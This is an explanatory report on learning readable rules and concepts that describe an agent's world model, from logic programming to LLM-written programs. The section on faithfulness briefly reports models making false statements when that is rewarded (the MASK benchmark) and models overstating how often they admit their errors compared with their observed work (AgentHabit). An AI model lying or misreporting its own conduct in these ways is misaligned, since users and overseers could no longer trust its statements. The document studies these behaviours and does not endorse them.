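# Human-readable rules and concepts as a way to understand what an AI agent has learned about its environment

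## What an agent learns and what it means to write it down

In artificial intelligence, an agent is a system that observes an environment, chooses actions and learns from the results. The environment can be a board game, a factory floor or a computer's file system. By acting, the agent learns what its actions do, which situations are alike and what to avoid. Most agents today store this knowledge in the weights of a neural network, which are numbers that people can't interpret by reading them. Researchers have long wanted to express the same knowledge as rules and concepts that people can read, dispute and check. Cropper and Dumančić (2020), in *Inductive Logic Programming At 30*, trace the idea of learning in predicate logic to a 1964 proposal. Current work also draws on studies of trained networks and on language models that write down their findings.

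### A grid with a key, a door and a hazard

In a simple example, a wall divides a small grid into two rooms. The agent starts in the left room and must reach a goal in the right one. A locked door fills the only gap in the wall, and the left room contains a key and one cell of lava. The agent can step up, down, left or right. Stepping onto the key picks it up, pushing against the door while holding the key opens it, and stepping onto lava ends the attempt. Researchers use test worlds much like this one, partly because a person can know all their rules.

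Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and reward. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) sets out the terms. A *state* describes the environment at one moment. In this grid, it includes where everything is, whether the agent holds the key and whether the door is open. An *action* is one of the four steps. The *transition function* gives the probability of each possible next state for any state and action. In this grid, each action in a given state can lead to only one next state. The *policy* maps what the agent observes to what it does.

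A *world model* is whatever the agent has learned that predicts how its environment will change. The survey *World Models* (2026) requires only that it represent what useful prediction and control depend on, so it may omit the colour of the walls but not the position of a key the agent needs. People use the term loosely, though, and Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025), in *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn*, object to inferring a world model from good performance alone. A program could predict every position in noughts and crosses by looking up move sequences in a stored table, and they see little use in saying that such a program has a model of the game.

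A *rule* is a general statement of the form "if these conditions hold, this follows". Four rules cover most of what matters in the grid:

1. If the agent steps onto the cell where the key lies, it picks up the key.
2. If the agent holds the key and pushes against the door, the door opens.
3. If the agent steps onto lava, the attempt ends.
4. If the agent pushes against the door without a key, it stays where it is.

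Here are the same rules in the notation of logic programming, with a fifth line that the fourth rule needs:

```
picks_up(A,K) :- agent(A), key(K), lies_on(K,C), steps_onto(A,C).
opens(D)      :- agent(A), door(D), key(K), holds(A,K), pushes(A,D).
ends(A)       :- agent(A), lava(C), steps_onto(A,C).
stays(A)      :- agent(A), door(D), pushes(A,D), not has_key(A).
has_key(A)    :- agent(A), key(K), holds(A,K).
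```

The sign `:-` means "if", and a comma means "and". The conclusion is on the left (the head of the rule) and the conditions are on the right (the body). Capital letters are variables, and the rule holds for any objects that replace them. So the second line means that, for any agent A, door D and key K, D opens if A holds K and pushes against D. The order of the conditions does not affect the meaning. Logic programs usually interpret `not` under what Cropper and Dumančić call the closed-world assumption, which counts anything the program cannot prove as false, so nobody has to list the keys that the agent is not holding.

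The lower-case words before the brackets are *predicates*, which are properties or relations that are true or false of objects. `key(K)` is a property of one thing, and `holds(A,K)` is a relation between two. Replacing the variables with names gives a fact, such as `holds(robot,key1)`, and a list of such facts can describe a whole state. A *concept* is a reusable category or relation that rules can refer to, which in a logic-based system means a predicate. The last line of the program defines the concept `has_key` using simpler ones. Predicates that people supply before learning starts are part of the *background knowledge*. A learner that introduces a predicate unprompted is doing *predicate invention*. The *comprehensibility* of rules is how well people who have read them can apply them to new cases, so measuring it requires trials with people.

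All five lines describe the grid, and an agent could have every one of them and still not know what to do next. That takes a rule about behaviour:

```
go_to(A,K) :- agent(A), key(K), not has_key(A).
```

In English, the rule is "if you have no key, go to the key." *GRAIL* (2026) describes a system for learning such policies and gives a similar rule for the video game *Kangaroo*, "if you are to the left of a ladder, go right." The system uses one set of predicates for actions and another for states.

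Either kind of rule can change while the other stays the same. In *Do We Still Need Reinforcement Learning*, Zhang, Cui and colleagues (2026) gave a coding agent the source code of various games, which amounts to a complete and readable set of environment rules, and had it write a program to play each one. On DoorKey, a standard grid much like the one above, the agent needed an average of 1,789 steps of play, including those used by failed drafts, to reach 80% success. DreamerV3, a reinforcement-learning system that learns its own world model, needed 400,000. The programs consist of rules about behaviour. For example, one for the combat game *StarCraft* makes a unit retreat when the nearest visible enemy of a certain type comes within 2.8 map units, a threshold the coding agent chose for tactical reasons. In *Neurosymbolic Learning of Interpretable World Models*, Andreoni, Ronzani and colleagues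 (2026) changed the environment rules instead. Their two-room grid has a button that opens the door. For one test, they made the door open and shut at every step once the agent had pressed the button, and they rewrote only the transition rules, keeping the trained network and the goal.

### Is the rule true, and does the agent use it?

We can ask two questions about a stated rule: whether it is true of the environment, and whether the agent uses it. An agent uses a rule if the rule produces its behaviour, and the degree to which a stated rule does so is its *faithfulness*. If a rule is advice about how to behave, it is neither true nor false of the environment, so the first question becomes whether following it works. The answers to the two questions vary independently, which gives four cases.

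| Stated rule | True of the grid? | Used by the agent? | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|---|
| "The door opens if you hold the key." | Yes | Yes | Fetches the key wherever it lies, then goes to the door |
| "The door opens if you hold the key." | Yes | No | Repeats a memorised series of steps that happens to cross the key's cell |
| "Red floor ends the attempt." | No | Yes | Walks round every red cell, because lava was the only red thing in training |
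| "The door opens after three pushes." | No | No | Fetches the key and opens the door with one push |

On the training grid, the agent that uses the key rule and the agent that memorised the route take the same steps, so nobody could tell them apart. If the key is moved, the second agent walks its old path and ends up in front of a locked door. Liu (2026), in *Agents Cannot Hand Over What They Have Not Yet Understood*, built this kind of change into 56 small text worlds with hidden rules. Each world has sixteen versions with the same rules and different layouts, and replaying one version's solution on another reaches the goal at most 5% of the time.

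An agent given the right rule may still not act on it. *Doing What They Say, Not What They Reason* (2026) reports that putting the correct decision rule for poker into the prompts of three language models did not reliably bring any model's play closer to the rule than other prompts did. One of the models, Haiku, evidently had the rule but misapplied it.

The red-floor agent holds a false belief, and the statement describes that belief correctly. An inspector who checked the statement against the grid would reject it, and would lose the only line from which one could predict that the agent will refuse to walk down a harmless red corridor. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that whether a model's answers are correct must play no part in judging an explanation's faithfulness, because one needs to understand a model's mistakes as much as its successes.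 They also argue against using human judgment to evaluate faithfulness. People can judge whether an explanation is convincing, which Jacovi and Goldberg call plausibility, but people who could judge whether it matches the model's workings would not need the explanation. In their example, a judge sees a model's forecast that a defendant will reoffend, and an unfaithful explanation of that forecast is worse if it is persuasive.

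Language models show a similar split on a large scale. *The MASK Benchmark* (Ren, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) put models in situations that rewarded a false statement about some fact. It also asked them about the same fact several times in neutral terms, and took a consistent answer as the model's belief. Comparing belief with fact gave a score for accuracy, and comparing statement with belief gave a score for honesty. Across 27 models, accuracy rose with the computing power used in training (a rank correlation of 0.87) while honesty fell (−0.60). The models date from early 2025, and the figures have surely changed since. The method is also limited because it infers belief from what the model says, whereas we can watch where the agent in the grid walks.

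### Where readable rules come from

An inspector cannot tell from a neural network's weights what the agent will do in a situation nobody has tried, and without a more readable description can only run the agent and watch. A rule that accurately describes the agent's behavior also covers untried situations, so a person can find a mistake such as the red-floor belief before the agent acts on it.

There are three ways to get such rules: have a system learn them in readable form, extract them from a trained network, or ask the agent to state them.

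*Inductive logic programming* (ILP), a field that dates from 1991, learns logical rules directly. The learner receives background knowledge, examples and counterexamples, and searches for rules that cover the examples and exclude the counterexamples. Cropper and Dumančić illustrate this with four people, of whom only Alice is happy. The rule "Lego builders are happy" fails because Bob builds Lego for a living and is unhappy. "Estate agents are happy" leaves out Alice. "Lego builders who enjoy Lego are happy" fits all four people. An agent can also learn its world model this way. *Continual learning and refinement of causal models through dynamic predicate invention* (Crespo-Fernández, Ray and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent in a lava-filled grid that revised its rules whenever a prediction failed. By step 23 it had settled on 43 rules, including one that says moving into lava causes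 death. A planning program then used these rules to choose the agent's actions.

When a planner works from the rules, the agent uses them by construction, but there is still doubt about *grounding*, the link between a symbol in the model and the thing it stands for in the world. In Crespo-Fernández's grid, people had encoded the basic predicates by hand. Andreoni and colleagues had people supply the rules and left a neural network to learn, from images, which cells the words "agent", "wall" and "lava" apply to. Under one of their rules, if the agent moves right and stays in the same cell, the cell to its right is a wall. A network can satisfy that rule by finding no agent anywhere, since the condition then never holds. Andreoni and colleagues prevented this by keeping the training signal away from the "if" part of such rules. The rules were the same, and equally true, with and without this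 restriction, but in the hardest version of the grid the network recognised every concept with it, for a score of 1.00, and scored only 0.25 without it.

*Extraction* starts from a model that nobody trained to contain readable rules. Often the researcher trains a second, simpler policy to imitate the first, and reads that. Saulières lists 34 works that do so, against 54 that learn an understandable policy from the outset; half of the 34 produce decision trees, and just two produce sets of rules. Imitation does not solve the problem of the memorised route, since a copy can match every step the original takes on the grids at hand and still work differently. Li and colleagues look inside the network instead. In the grid example, they would test whether some simple function of its internal activity gives the answer to "does the agent hold the key?", and whether the network's output depends on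 that answer. They also check whether the same function works on the raw image. If it does, for instance because a key icon lights up in one corner, then the network did not have to learn anything to represent the key.

Asking the agent what it has learned became a serious option with language models, which can answer in sentences. The agent in *Memento 3* (2026) keeps a rulebook in ordinary language alongside a program that predicts its environment, so a reader of the rulebook has to check whether the program matches it. Liu had agents write notes of at most 300 characters for a successor and graded the notes fact by fact against the hidden rules. After five rounds of play, with each agent passing its note to the next, the notes from the two strongest models gave about half of the facts correctly, got about one in twenty wrong, and left out the rest.

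That grading tests whether a rule is true. Testing whether agents use a rule requires comparing what they report about themselves with what they do. *AgentHabit* (2026) made this comparison for the everyday habits of 14 models. When asked how they deal with their own errors, the models chose "explicit admission" in 96% of their answers, but the figure in their observed work was 23%.

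## Rules about what an action does

To plan, an agent has to predict what its actions will do. A *transition rule* captures one such prediction in readable form. It has three parts: an action, the conditions under which the rule applies, and the effects that follow. For the locked door in the grid, it could look like this:

```
push(D):  door(D), has_key  ->  open(D)
```

The action comes before the colon, the conditions before the arrow and the effects after it. Some actions can end in more than one way even when the conditions are the same. The rule then lists several *outcomes*, each with a probability, and the probabilities add up to 1. If the lock sometimes sticks, we might have:

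```
push(D):  door(D), has_key  ->  0.9: open(D)
                                0.1: no change
```

Neither rule mentions the walls, the lava or the key in the agent's hand. A person assumes that these stay the same, but a program needs an explicit instruction that whatever a rule does not change stays as it was. Researchers call this the *frame assumption*. Without it, every rule would have to list everything the action leaves unchanged. In the notation of *Learning Symbolic Models of Stochastic Domains* (Pasula, Zettlemoyer and Kaelbling, 2007), a complete description of two blocks and a table takes 25 facts, and picking up a block changes only a few of them. The paper also applies the assumption to situations that no rule covers, predicting that nothing changes. This makes the grid's fourth rule, about pushing the door without a key, unnecessary.

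The drawback is that a gap in the rules looks the same as a prediction that nothing changes. If opening the door also set off an alarm, rules that left out the alarm would predict silence, and a reader couldn't tell that the learner had never checked for one.

### Learning rules from attempts

Pasula and colleagues wanted a robot to learn such rules in a world where actions can fail. They simulated a gripper above a table of blocks with realistic physics, so blocks slipped and piles fell over. The learner receives examples, each consisting of the state before an action, the action and the state after, and looks for the set of rules that best explains them.

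An action such as `pickup(X)` specifies only the block to pick up, but it also affects whatever X stands on. A rule can therefore refer to other objects by description, such as "the Y that X is on", if exactly one object fits. Rules can also have a *noise* outcome for results too rare or too messy to describe, such as the many ways a tower can collapse. The learner estimates how often noise occurs but does not model the results.

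To compare rule sets, the learner gives each one a score:

```
score = (sum over all attempts of log P(what happened))
        - 0.5 x (number of literals in the rules)
```

A literal is a predicate with its arguments, or the negation of one, and the count includes literals in both conditions and effects. The first term is the log-likelihood, which rises towards zero as the rules give higher probabilities to what happened. The second term penalizes complexity. Without it, the learner could write a separate rule for every past attempt, with conditions so specific that the rules explained those attempts perfectly but were useless for the next one.

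Here is how the trade-off works in an invented case. Suppose a robot has tried 20 times to pick up a block, ten times with a dry gripper and ten with a wet one. It succeeded nine times dry and five times wet. A learner that ignores the water would write one rule:

```
pickup(X):  hand_empty  ->  0.7: in_hand(X)
                            0.3: no change
```

The probabilities are just the observed proportions, 14 and 6 out of 20, since those make the record as likely as possible. With natural logarithms, the log-likelihood is 14 ln 0.7 + 6 ln 0.3, or about −12.2. The alternative is to split the rule in two:

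```
pickup(X):  hand_empty, not wet  ->  0.9: in_hand(X)
                                     0.1: no change
pickup(X):  hand_empty, wet      ->  0.5: in_hand(X)
                                     0.5: no change
```

The log-likelihood is now 9 ln 0.9 + ln 0.1 + 10 ln 0.5, or about −10.2. This is slightly more than 2 above the single rule's, so the split improves the score only if the penalty for the added literals is smaller than that difference. The single rule has two literals and the pair has six, because each rule in the pair contains `hand_empty`, `in_hand(X)` and a literal for wetness. At 0.5 per literal, the four extra literals add a penalty of exactly 2, so the split scores higher by less than 0.04.

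Twenty attempts barely justify a condition that most people would think obvious, and the result depends on the base of the logarithm. Pasula and colleagues use base 10 in their worked example, which would shrink the gain here to about 0.9, too little to justify the condition. Still in base 10, sixty attempts with the same success rates would triple the gain to about 2.7, enough for two rules.

Finding the best rule set is NP-hard, meaning roughly that no known method does it quickly in every case, so the learner searches greedily. It begins with a single default rule that treats every change as noise. At each step it generates many altered rule sets, scores them and keeps the best, and it stops when no alteration improves the score. In one kind of alteration, the learner takes an attempt that only the default rule covers and writes a new rule containing every condition that held at the time.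 It then deletes conditions as long as the score improves. There are ten other kinds of alteration, including dropping a condition, splitting a rule on a new condition (as with the wet gripper) and bringing in another object. For each candidate, the learner runs inner searches to fill in the outcomes and their probabilities.

Their worked example has three attempts to put one block on another, two of them with a third block in the way. The default rule alone scores −21. Adding a first rule raises the score to −10.4, letting that rule refer to the block in the way raises it to −10.1, and adding a separate rule for an unobstructed target raises it to −4.6. The final rules are ones a person might write. If nothing is on the target, the held block lands on it. If another block is there, the held block lands on that block or on the table, with equal probability.

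The learner can also add concepts to its vocabulary. In the simulator it starts with little more than `on(X,Y)`, which is true when X presses down on Y. It combines existing predicates into candidate concepts, runs the rule learner, keeps the concepts that appear in the rules, and builds the next round from those. Chaining `on` gives "above", and "above X, with nothing on it" gives the top of X's stack. The second concept is useful because the gripper comes down from above, so an attempt to pick up a block in the middle of a stack usually catches the top one instead. A complex enough concept could match only one training example, so the score includes a further penalty for each concept the rules use.

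To test the rules, Pasula and colleagues gave them to a planner and rewarded it for the average height of the blocks. Doing nothing earned 9.2, and a person directing the gripper earned 16.2. The full learner earned nearly as much as the person. It also matched a version given six hand-written concepts, all of which the full learner had discovered itself. Two reduced versions earned about as much as doing nothing. One had no noise outcome, and the other had only the traditional vocabulary of blocks-world research, which lacks terms for height and the top of a stack.

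In two simpler worlds, rules with variables generally needed fewer examples than rules about named objects. The exception was an action that sometimes takes a driver on foot to a random neighbouring place. The notation cannot express this compactly, and learners that could name individual places eventually did better.

The setup made these results much easier to achieve. The simulator supplied correct facts about which block rested on which, so the learner did not have to solve the grounding problem. The attempts also took place in randomly constructed situations, chosen so that the action could change something in about half of them, whereas an agent that explores for itself may never see the cases it needs.

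### Rules that a language model proposes

A language model can often propose a plausible rule from one or two transitions, because its training text describes what things like doors and pickaxes are for. The main difficulty is then ruling out the wrong proposals.

*One Life to Learn* (Khan, Prasad and colleagues, 2026) describes OneLife, a system that learns the rules of the survival game Crafter from a single episode of play. A language model explores the game with instructions to discover as many of its mechanics as possible. It is given general information about the genre, such as that there will be enemies and things to collect, but no rules or reward. The system then goes through the recording step by step and, for each attribute that changed, uses a language model to write a "law", a short piece of Python with a precondition and an effect. The effect can be a probability distribution,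 so laws can describe creatures that move partly at random.

Many of the laws are wrong, so OneLife learns a weight for each law instead of checking them one by one. When several laws predict the same attribute, it raises each law's probabilities to the power of that law's weight and multiplies the results. It adjusts the weights to make the recorded episode as likely as possible. Each transition changes only the weights of laws that applied to it and predicted the attribute in question. The weights of bad laws fall towards zero, so those laws stop affecting the predictions.

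Khan and colleagues tested the resulting model by having it rank 7 to 11 possible next states, all but one of which broke a rule of the game. It ranked the true state first 18.7% of the time, compared with 8.5% for random guessing and 10.8% for the same laws weighted by the method of an earlier system, PoE-World. OneLife also had a better average rank on 16 of 23 game mechanics. That is a clear improvement, but the model still ranked an impossible state first in about four cases out of five. It was accurate enough for coarse choices. In three scenarios with two plans each, simulating both plans identified the better one every time. Its estimates of how much better were less reliable. In one scenario, making a sword before fighting zombies was worth twice as much as fighting at once, but the model's estimates were 2.03 and 1.67.

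*WALL-E 2.0* (Zhou, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model as the world model and learns only corrections to it. Before each action, the model predicts whether the action will succeed. After the agent has played for a while, a language model reads the recorded transitions, writes English rules about when actions fail, such as "making a tool fails if there is no table nearby", and translates each rule into a Python function. When a function contradicts the model's prediction, the system uses the function's answer. The system also keeps graphs of what each item requires and where things are.

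The system keeps a rule only if it corrects a wrong prediction. It first picks the rule that corrects the most errors, then the one that corrects the most of the remaining errors, and so on until no rule corrects any more. In Mars, a set of Crafter worlds with altered mechanics, the learned knowledge eventually corrected 92.3% of the language model's initial errors, and the agent's average reward rose from 3.6 to 6.7. Without the pruning step, the average reward was 1.5, lower than with no rules at all.

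This pruning also deletes true rules if the language model already predicts the outcome correctly without them, so the remaining rules cover only the model's mistakes. They show a reader where the environment differs from the model's predictions, but most of what the agent relies on is still in the network's weights. The rules also correct predictions without determining what the agent does. The agent receives a warning and can plan again, but after a fixed number of tries it carries out its latest plan regardless.

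Some systems write a world model without any experience of the environment. *Agent2World* (Hu, Xia and colleagues, 2025) starts from a description in ordinary language. One language-model agent searches the web for missing details, a second writes the model, a third writes tests for individual functions, and a fourth tries to play in the model. The second agent then revises the model using their reports.

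On 103 descriptions, GPT-4.1 mini working alone produced a valid model in PDDL, a standard notation for planning problems, 45.5% of the time, and the full team did so 93.1% of the time. The team's models still contained errors. On a scale where 100 means complete agreement with the reference version, they scored 87 for predicates, 64 for conditions and 68 for effects, so the team recovered the vocabulary better than the rules. In a separate set of physics-based environments, revision first removed formal errors, such as functions with the wrong number of arguments, and most of the remaining errors were about how the environment behaves. The tests come from the same description as the model, so passing them is weak evidence that the model matches the environment.

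### Programs that must reproduce the record

Several systems from 2026 take on a stricter test, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small video games with no instructions, in which the player must discover both the rules and the goal. In executable world model approaches, a coding agent writes the whole game as a Python program and plans inside the program before making real moves. *Executable World Models for ARC-AGI-3 in the Era of Coding Agents* (2026) reports that an early version, from May, solved 15 of the 25 public games with GPT-5.5 and 8 with GPT-5.4. It also had the agent rewrite its program in simpler terms, an informal counterpart to the complexity penalty in Pasula's score.

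The system in *OPINE-World* (Courtis, Li and Sanner, 2026) had solved 21 games with GPT-5.5 by July. On a measure that compares an agent's use of moves with people's, the model scored 0.5% by itself and 84.3% inside the system. The system keeps its guesses in English and turns them into Python when they are definite enough. It replays every recorded transition through the program, and the next version must explain any mismatch. The agent also tests the program by acting on plans made with it, which advances the game when the plans work. When a prediction fails, the agent abandons the plan and collects related cases to help repair the program.

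The system also counts how each type of object has responded to each action. Because it assumes that the games are deterministic, mixed results mean that the rule is missing a condition. Under that assumption, the robot with 14 successes and 6 failures could conclude without a score that something like wetness mattered, and would only have to find out what. Courtis and colleagues direct exploration towards such cases, and efficiency dropped by 20 points when they removed this part of the system.

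The verifier in *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) replays from the first level and requires the program to reproduce every settled frame, a 64 by 64 grid of cells, exactly. However, the coding agent itself decides whether to run the verifier and whether to act on its results. According to *Memento 3*, the study found that exact verification was consistently useful, but that requiring the agent to keep an executable model did not always improve play.

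A program can also avoid errors by predicting very little. *Tycho* (2026) guards against this by separately measuring how much of the screen the program predicts. One configuration triggers repairs if fewer than 99.9% of the accepted predictions match, or if the program covers less than 75% of what it should. Neither check rules out a program that has memorised the record, like the lookup table for noughts and crosses. Only new situations can expose memorisation, which is why a failed plan is useful evidence.

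### Logic, code and English compared

The three forms differ in what they can express, and also in how much work they leave to the reader.

| | Logical rules | Program code | English sentences |
|---|---|---|---|
| What it can express | Objects, relations and a short list of outcomes | Anything a computer can calculate, including loops, counters and the appearance of the screen | Almost anything, including half-formed guesses |
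| How to test it on recorded transitions | Calculate the probability that the rules give to each result | Run the program and compare its output with the record | Have a person or language model judge each case, or translate it into code |
| What a reader can check without running it | When a rule applies and what it changes | What one short function does, but seldom how many of them combine | The general idea, but often not its exact limits |

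Logical rules are the easiest for a reader to understand. According to one rule that Pasula's learner produced, an empty gripper that tries to pick up a small block sitting on another block lifts both 80% of the time. Anyone can compare this with what they know about grippers, and under the frame assumption, anything the rule doesn't mention stays the same. But the notation is better suited to small worlds. Khan and colleagues chose Python because a full description of Crafter in PDDL became too large, and because language models write Python much better than the version of PDDL that handles probabilities.

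A short Python law can be just as easy to check. The OneLife law for making a stone pickaxe requires one piece of wood and one of stone. It does not mention a crafting table, although the successful plans in the same experiments place a table before making any tool. A reader who knows the game can quickly spot the missing condition. The law's weight is stored outside the code, however, and without it the reader cannot tell whether the law affects the predictions. For example, one printed law predicts that skeletons stand still and another that they wander. Both laws apply at all times, and only their weights determine how the model balances them.

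Rules written as code can also mislead a reader. One WALL-E 2.0 function checks whether the player has the materials for a tool, but it gets the list of materials by querying a language model when it runs, so the code alone doesn't show what the tool requires. Another function began as an English rule that one "should not" place a table when there is already one in view, which is advice about saving wood. The translation into code turned this advice into a prediction that the action fails. The two versions look like the same rule, so a reader would notice the change only by comparing them. The prediction is probably false, since one of the plans that Khan and colleagues tested in Crafter places a new table for every sword, which is wasteful but works.

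English is most useful before the agent knows enough to write code. In OPINE-World, a note can record that an object's colour may matter without committing the program to any particular effect. With these notes, the agent needed fewer moves and fewer rewrites early in a game than with code alone. But testing an English rule takes judgement. *From Traces to Agentic Worlds* (2026) has a language model review proposed rules against every recorded transition, including failures and near misses. The reviewer can correct a rule, split it into cases or lower its confidence, but it may not narrow a rule to the one command observed, and it drops any behaviour that fits only a single exact command. This instruction serves the same purpose as the older penalty on over-specific rules, and how well it works depends on the reviewer. In Memento 3, replay tests the program against the record, while a language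 model judges whether the program matches the English rulebook.

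## Concepts that an agent defines for itself

A rule can only mention things that the learner has a word for. Predicate invention, which the block-stacking learner of Pasula and colleagues used to extend its vocabulary, gets round this limit. The usual textbook example is about families. Suppose a learner knows everyone's mother and father and has to work out what a grandparent is. With only those two predicates, it needs four rules:

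```
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), mother(C,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- mother(A,C), father(C,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), mother(C,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- father(A,C), father(C,B).
```

If it can introduce a predicate of its own, it needs three:

```
inv1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
inv1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
grandparent(A,B) :- inv1(A,C), inv1(C,B).
```

The predicate `inv1` means "parent", but the learner has no access to the English word, so it makes up a label. The new predicate saves only one rule for grandparents, but great-grandparents would take eight rules in the first vocabulary and only one more in the second. It also fills gaps in the examples. If none of the examples includes a father's mother, a learner with the first vocabulary has no reason to write the third of its four rules, but `inv1` still covers that case. Inventing the predicate is difficult because nobody gives the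 learner examples of parents, so it must decide what the new word should mean as well as how to use it.

### Shorthand and hidden states

"Parent" is a *shorthand concept*. Replacing `inv1` with its definition wherever it appears makes the rules longer but doesn't change their predictions. The predicate `has_key` in the grid world is also shorthand.

Some useful concepts have no such definition. Suppose the agent in the grid can see only the room it is in. It notices a second key in the left room, leaves it there and walks through the door to the right room. It can't see whether the key is still there, and its view would be the same if someone had taken the key. "The key is still in the other room" is a *hidden-state concept*. *A Mechanism for Early Piagetian Learning* (Drescher, 1987) describes a program that creates concepts like this, for states that are "not mere logical combinations"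 of those it already represents.

A person can read the definition of a shorthand concept, but to understand a hidden-state concept, they have to find out what makes the agent treat it as true or false.

### How the lava agent built its vocabulary

The agent that Crespo-Fernández and colleagues placed in a lava-filled grid invented shorthand concepts as it explored. Of the 43 clauses in its final model, 28 define invented predicates, 13 predict changes and two are constraints, which say that the agent cannot be in two places or be both dead and alive. Here are the five definitions and two predictions that the paper prints, in the notation used above:

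```
p4(A,B)   :- at(A,B), alive(A).
p3(A,C,D) :- p4(A,B), adjacent(B,C,D).
p2(A,B)   :- move(C), p3(A,C,B).
p1(A,B)   :- p2(A,B), not wall(B).
p5(A)     :- p2(A,B), is_lava(B).

next: at(A,B) :- p1(A,B).
next: dead(A) :- p5(A).
```

The definitions build on each other. `p4` holds if agent A is alive in cell B. `p3` finds the cell D next to the agent in direction C, and `p2` selects the cell in the direction the agent is now moving, so it means "moving towards a cell". The model uses `p2` twice, once with "the cell is not a wall" to predict movement and once with "the cell is lava" to predict death.

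If the agent steps east into lava, `p2` is true of the lava cell. `p1` is also true of it because lava is not a wall, and `p5` is true too. The model therefore predicts that the agent will be in the lava cell and dead. The two constraints remove the old facts that it was alive and in the previous cell. Without invented predicates, the two prediction rules would each have five conditions, four of them the same.

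The learner produced only the labels `p1` to `p5`. The researchers added the English descriptions as comments, such as "Agent A moving towards cell B" for `p2`. Each definition is a single line, so a reader can check the comments. The comment on `p1`, "Valid move", is slightly misleading because `p1` also holds for a step into lava, which means the move is possible but not necessarily safe.

The agent starts with no rules, so under the frame assumption it predicts that nothing will change. When something does, it looks for an explanation that fits one of the rule templates it was given, such as these two:

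```
P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Z), R(Z,Y).
P(X,Y) :- Q(X,Y), R(Y).
```

The grandparent rule fits the first template and `p1` fits the second. The learner matches the left side to the surprising fact and tries to fill the right side from its existing knowledge. If a condition matches nothing, the learner tries to explain that condition by applying a template to it in turn, down to a fixed depth. Each intermediate step becomes an invented predicate. Before adding one, the learner checks for an existing predicate with the same definition and reuses it if there is one, which is how the rules for moving and dying can share `p2`.

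The learner keeps every explanation that fits, so the model grows sharply after an unexpected change. It shrinks when a predicted change does not happen, because the learner deletes the clauses that predicted it. For example, if a rule predicted that the agent always moves to the cell ahead, the learner would delete it the first time the agent walked into a wall.

Crespo-Fernández and colleagues prove that if the templates and depth limit allow a correct set of rules, the final model will contain it, because the learner deletes only clauses that have made a false prediction, and a correct clause never makes one. But incorrect clauses can also survive if nothing has happened to contradict them. The paper prints only nine of the 43 clauses, so a reader cannot tell how many of the others hold only in that run. The proof also requires a deterministic world. If a lock sometimes stuck, the agent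 would delete the true rule about keys the first time it did.

The agent first reached the goal in its second episode. PPO, a standard method for training neural networks by trial and reward, took about 128 episodes to reach it once and began to stabilize only after about 300. The learned rules also worked unchanged on a larger grid, because they refer to cells and directions in general rather than to particular locations.

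The comparison gives little evidence of how the two methods would do from the same starting point. People gave the logical agent its rule templates, the basic predicates for things like position, adjacency, walls and lava, and a type for each one. They also gave it a planning program and complete, correct information about the state. PPO had to learn from reward what to avoid. The researchers say a logic-based learner should be expected to do better on a grid.

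### Concepts that make planning succeed

The lava agent invents a predicate when it needs one to explain a change. A learner can also choose predicates by how much they help it plan. *Predicate Invention for Bilevel Planning* (Silver, Chitnis and colleagues, 2022) does this for simulated robots. The planner first searches for an outline, such as "pick up block 2, put it on block 3", and then looks for exact hand positions that carry it out. If it finds none, it tries another outline. With poorly chosen predicates, it wastes time on outlines that can never work.

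In a block-stacking world, the robot starts with the two predicates needed to state its goals, `On` and `OnTable`. The learner generates 200 candidate predicates from a small grammar that allows "not", "for all", and thresholds on a measured feature of an object. It then repeatedly adds the candidate that most reduces the estimated planning time, and stops when no candidate reduces it further.

To estimate planning time, the learner has to guess whether an outline will work without trying it. It does this by comparing the outline's length with that of a demonstration that solved the same task:

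```
chance of working = (1 - e) x e^d

d = difference in number of actions
e = 0.00001
```

The demonstrations are close to the shortest possible. If an outline is much shorter, the planner has probably overlooked something, since otherwise the demonstration would have used the shortcut. Silver and colleagues describe a task in which block 1 must end up on block 2 and block 2 on block 3, with block 4 in the way on top of block 2. The simplest real solution takes six actions, so the formula gives these values:

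| Predicates added | Shortest outline | Actions | Problem | Estimated chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Put 2 on 3, put 1 on 2 | 2 | The robot is not holding anything | 10⁻²⁰ |
| Holding | Pick up 2, put it on 3, pick up 1, put it on 2 | 4 | Block 4 is on block 2 | 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Holding, NothingAbove | Pick up 4, pick up 2, put 2 on 3, pick up 1, put it on 2 | 5 | The robot would be holding two blocks | 10⁻⁵ |
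| Holding, NothingAbove, HandEmpty | Pick up 4, put it on the table, then continue as in the second row | 6 | None | Nearly 1 |

The researchers again chose the names for these predicates, which the program labels P1, P3 and so on. Each predicate is shorthand, because the program can calculate it from the current state.

With the invented predicates, the robots solved 97% to 100% of new tasks in each of four worlds, about as many as with hand-designed predicates. With only the goal predicates, they solved 40% of tasks in the easiest world, 3% in the block world and none in the other two. But the method depended on people to supply the goal predicates, the robots' basic skills and an exact model of what each action does. The 50 to 200 demonstrations also came from a planner that used the hand-designed predicates, so human concepts had some influence on the data.

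Silver and colleagues also tried choosing predicates by how well they predict the next state, as much earlier work had done. This produced good predicates, but too few. In the block world, `Holding` and the goal predicates were enough to predict every demonstrated change, so the learner did not add `HandEmpty`, which the planner badly needs.

Concepts chosen for planning can mislead anyone who reads the rules as a description of the world. In a simpler world, where the robot moves blocks onto targets, the learner invented a predicate meaning "this block is not on any target" and made it a condition for picking up a block. The robot can physically pick up a block that is on a target, but there is no point in doing so, and the demonstrations presumably never showed it. The rule saves the planner time, but it is false as a statement about what is possible.

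A later system, described in *Bilevel Learning for Bilevel Planning* (Li, Silver and colleagues, 2025), uses a neural network instead of a written definition to decide whether each invented predicate is true. The program proposes which actions should make the predicate true or false, trains a network to fit that proposal, and uses the network's error to choose the next proposal. This allowed robots to work from complex input such as three-dimensional scans, and they solved 77% of unseen tasks on average. A person can still read that grasping an object makes a certain predicate true, but not what the predicate responds to in the scan, because that is encoded in the network's weights.

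### Drescher's schemas

Gary Drescher began working on hidden-state concepts around 1980. Following the psychologist Jean Piaget, he wanted to model how infants learn that objects still exist when out of sight. This report's most detailed source on the resulting program is Ramstad's *A Constructivist Approach to Artificial Intelligence Reexamined* (1993). Ramstad rebuilt the program from Drescher's thesis and book.

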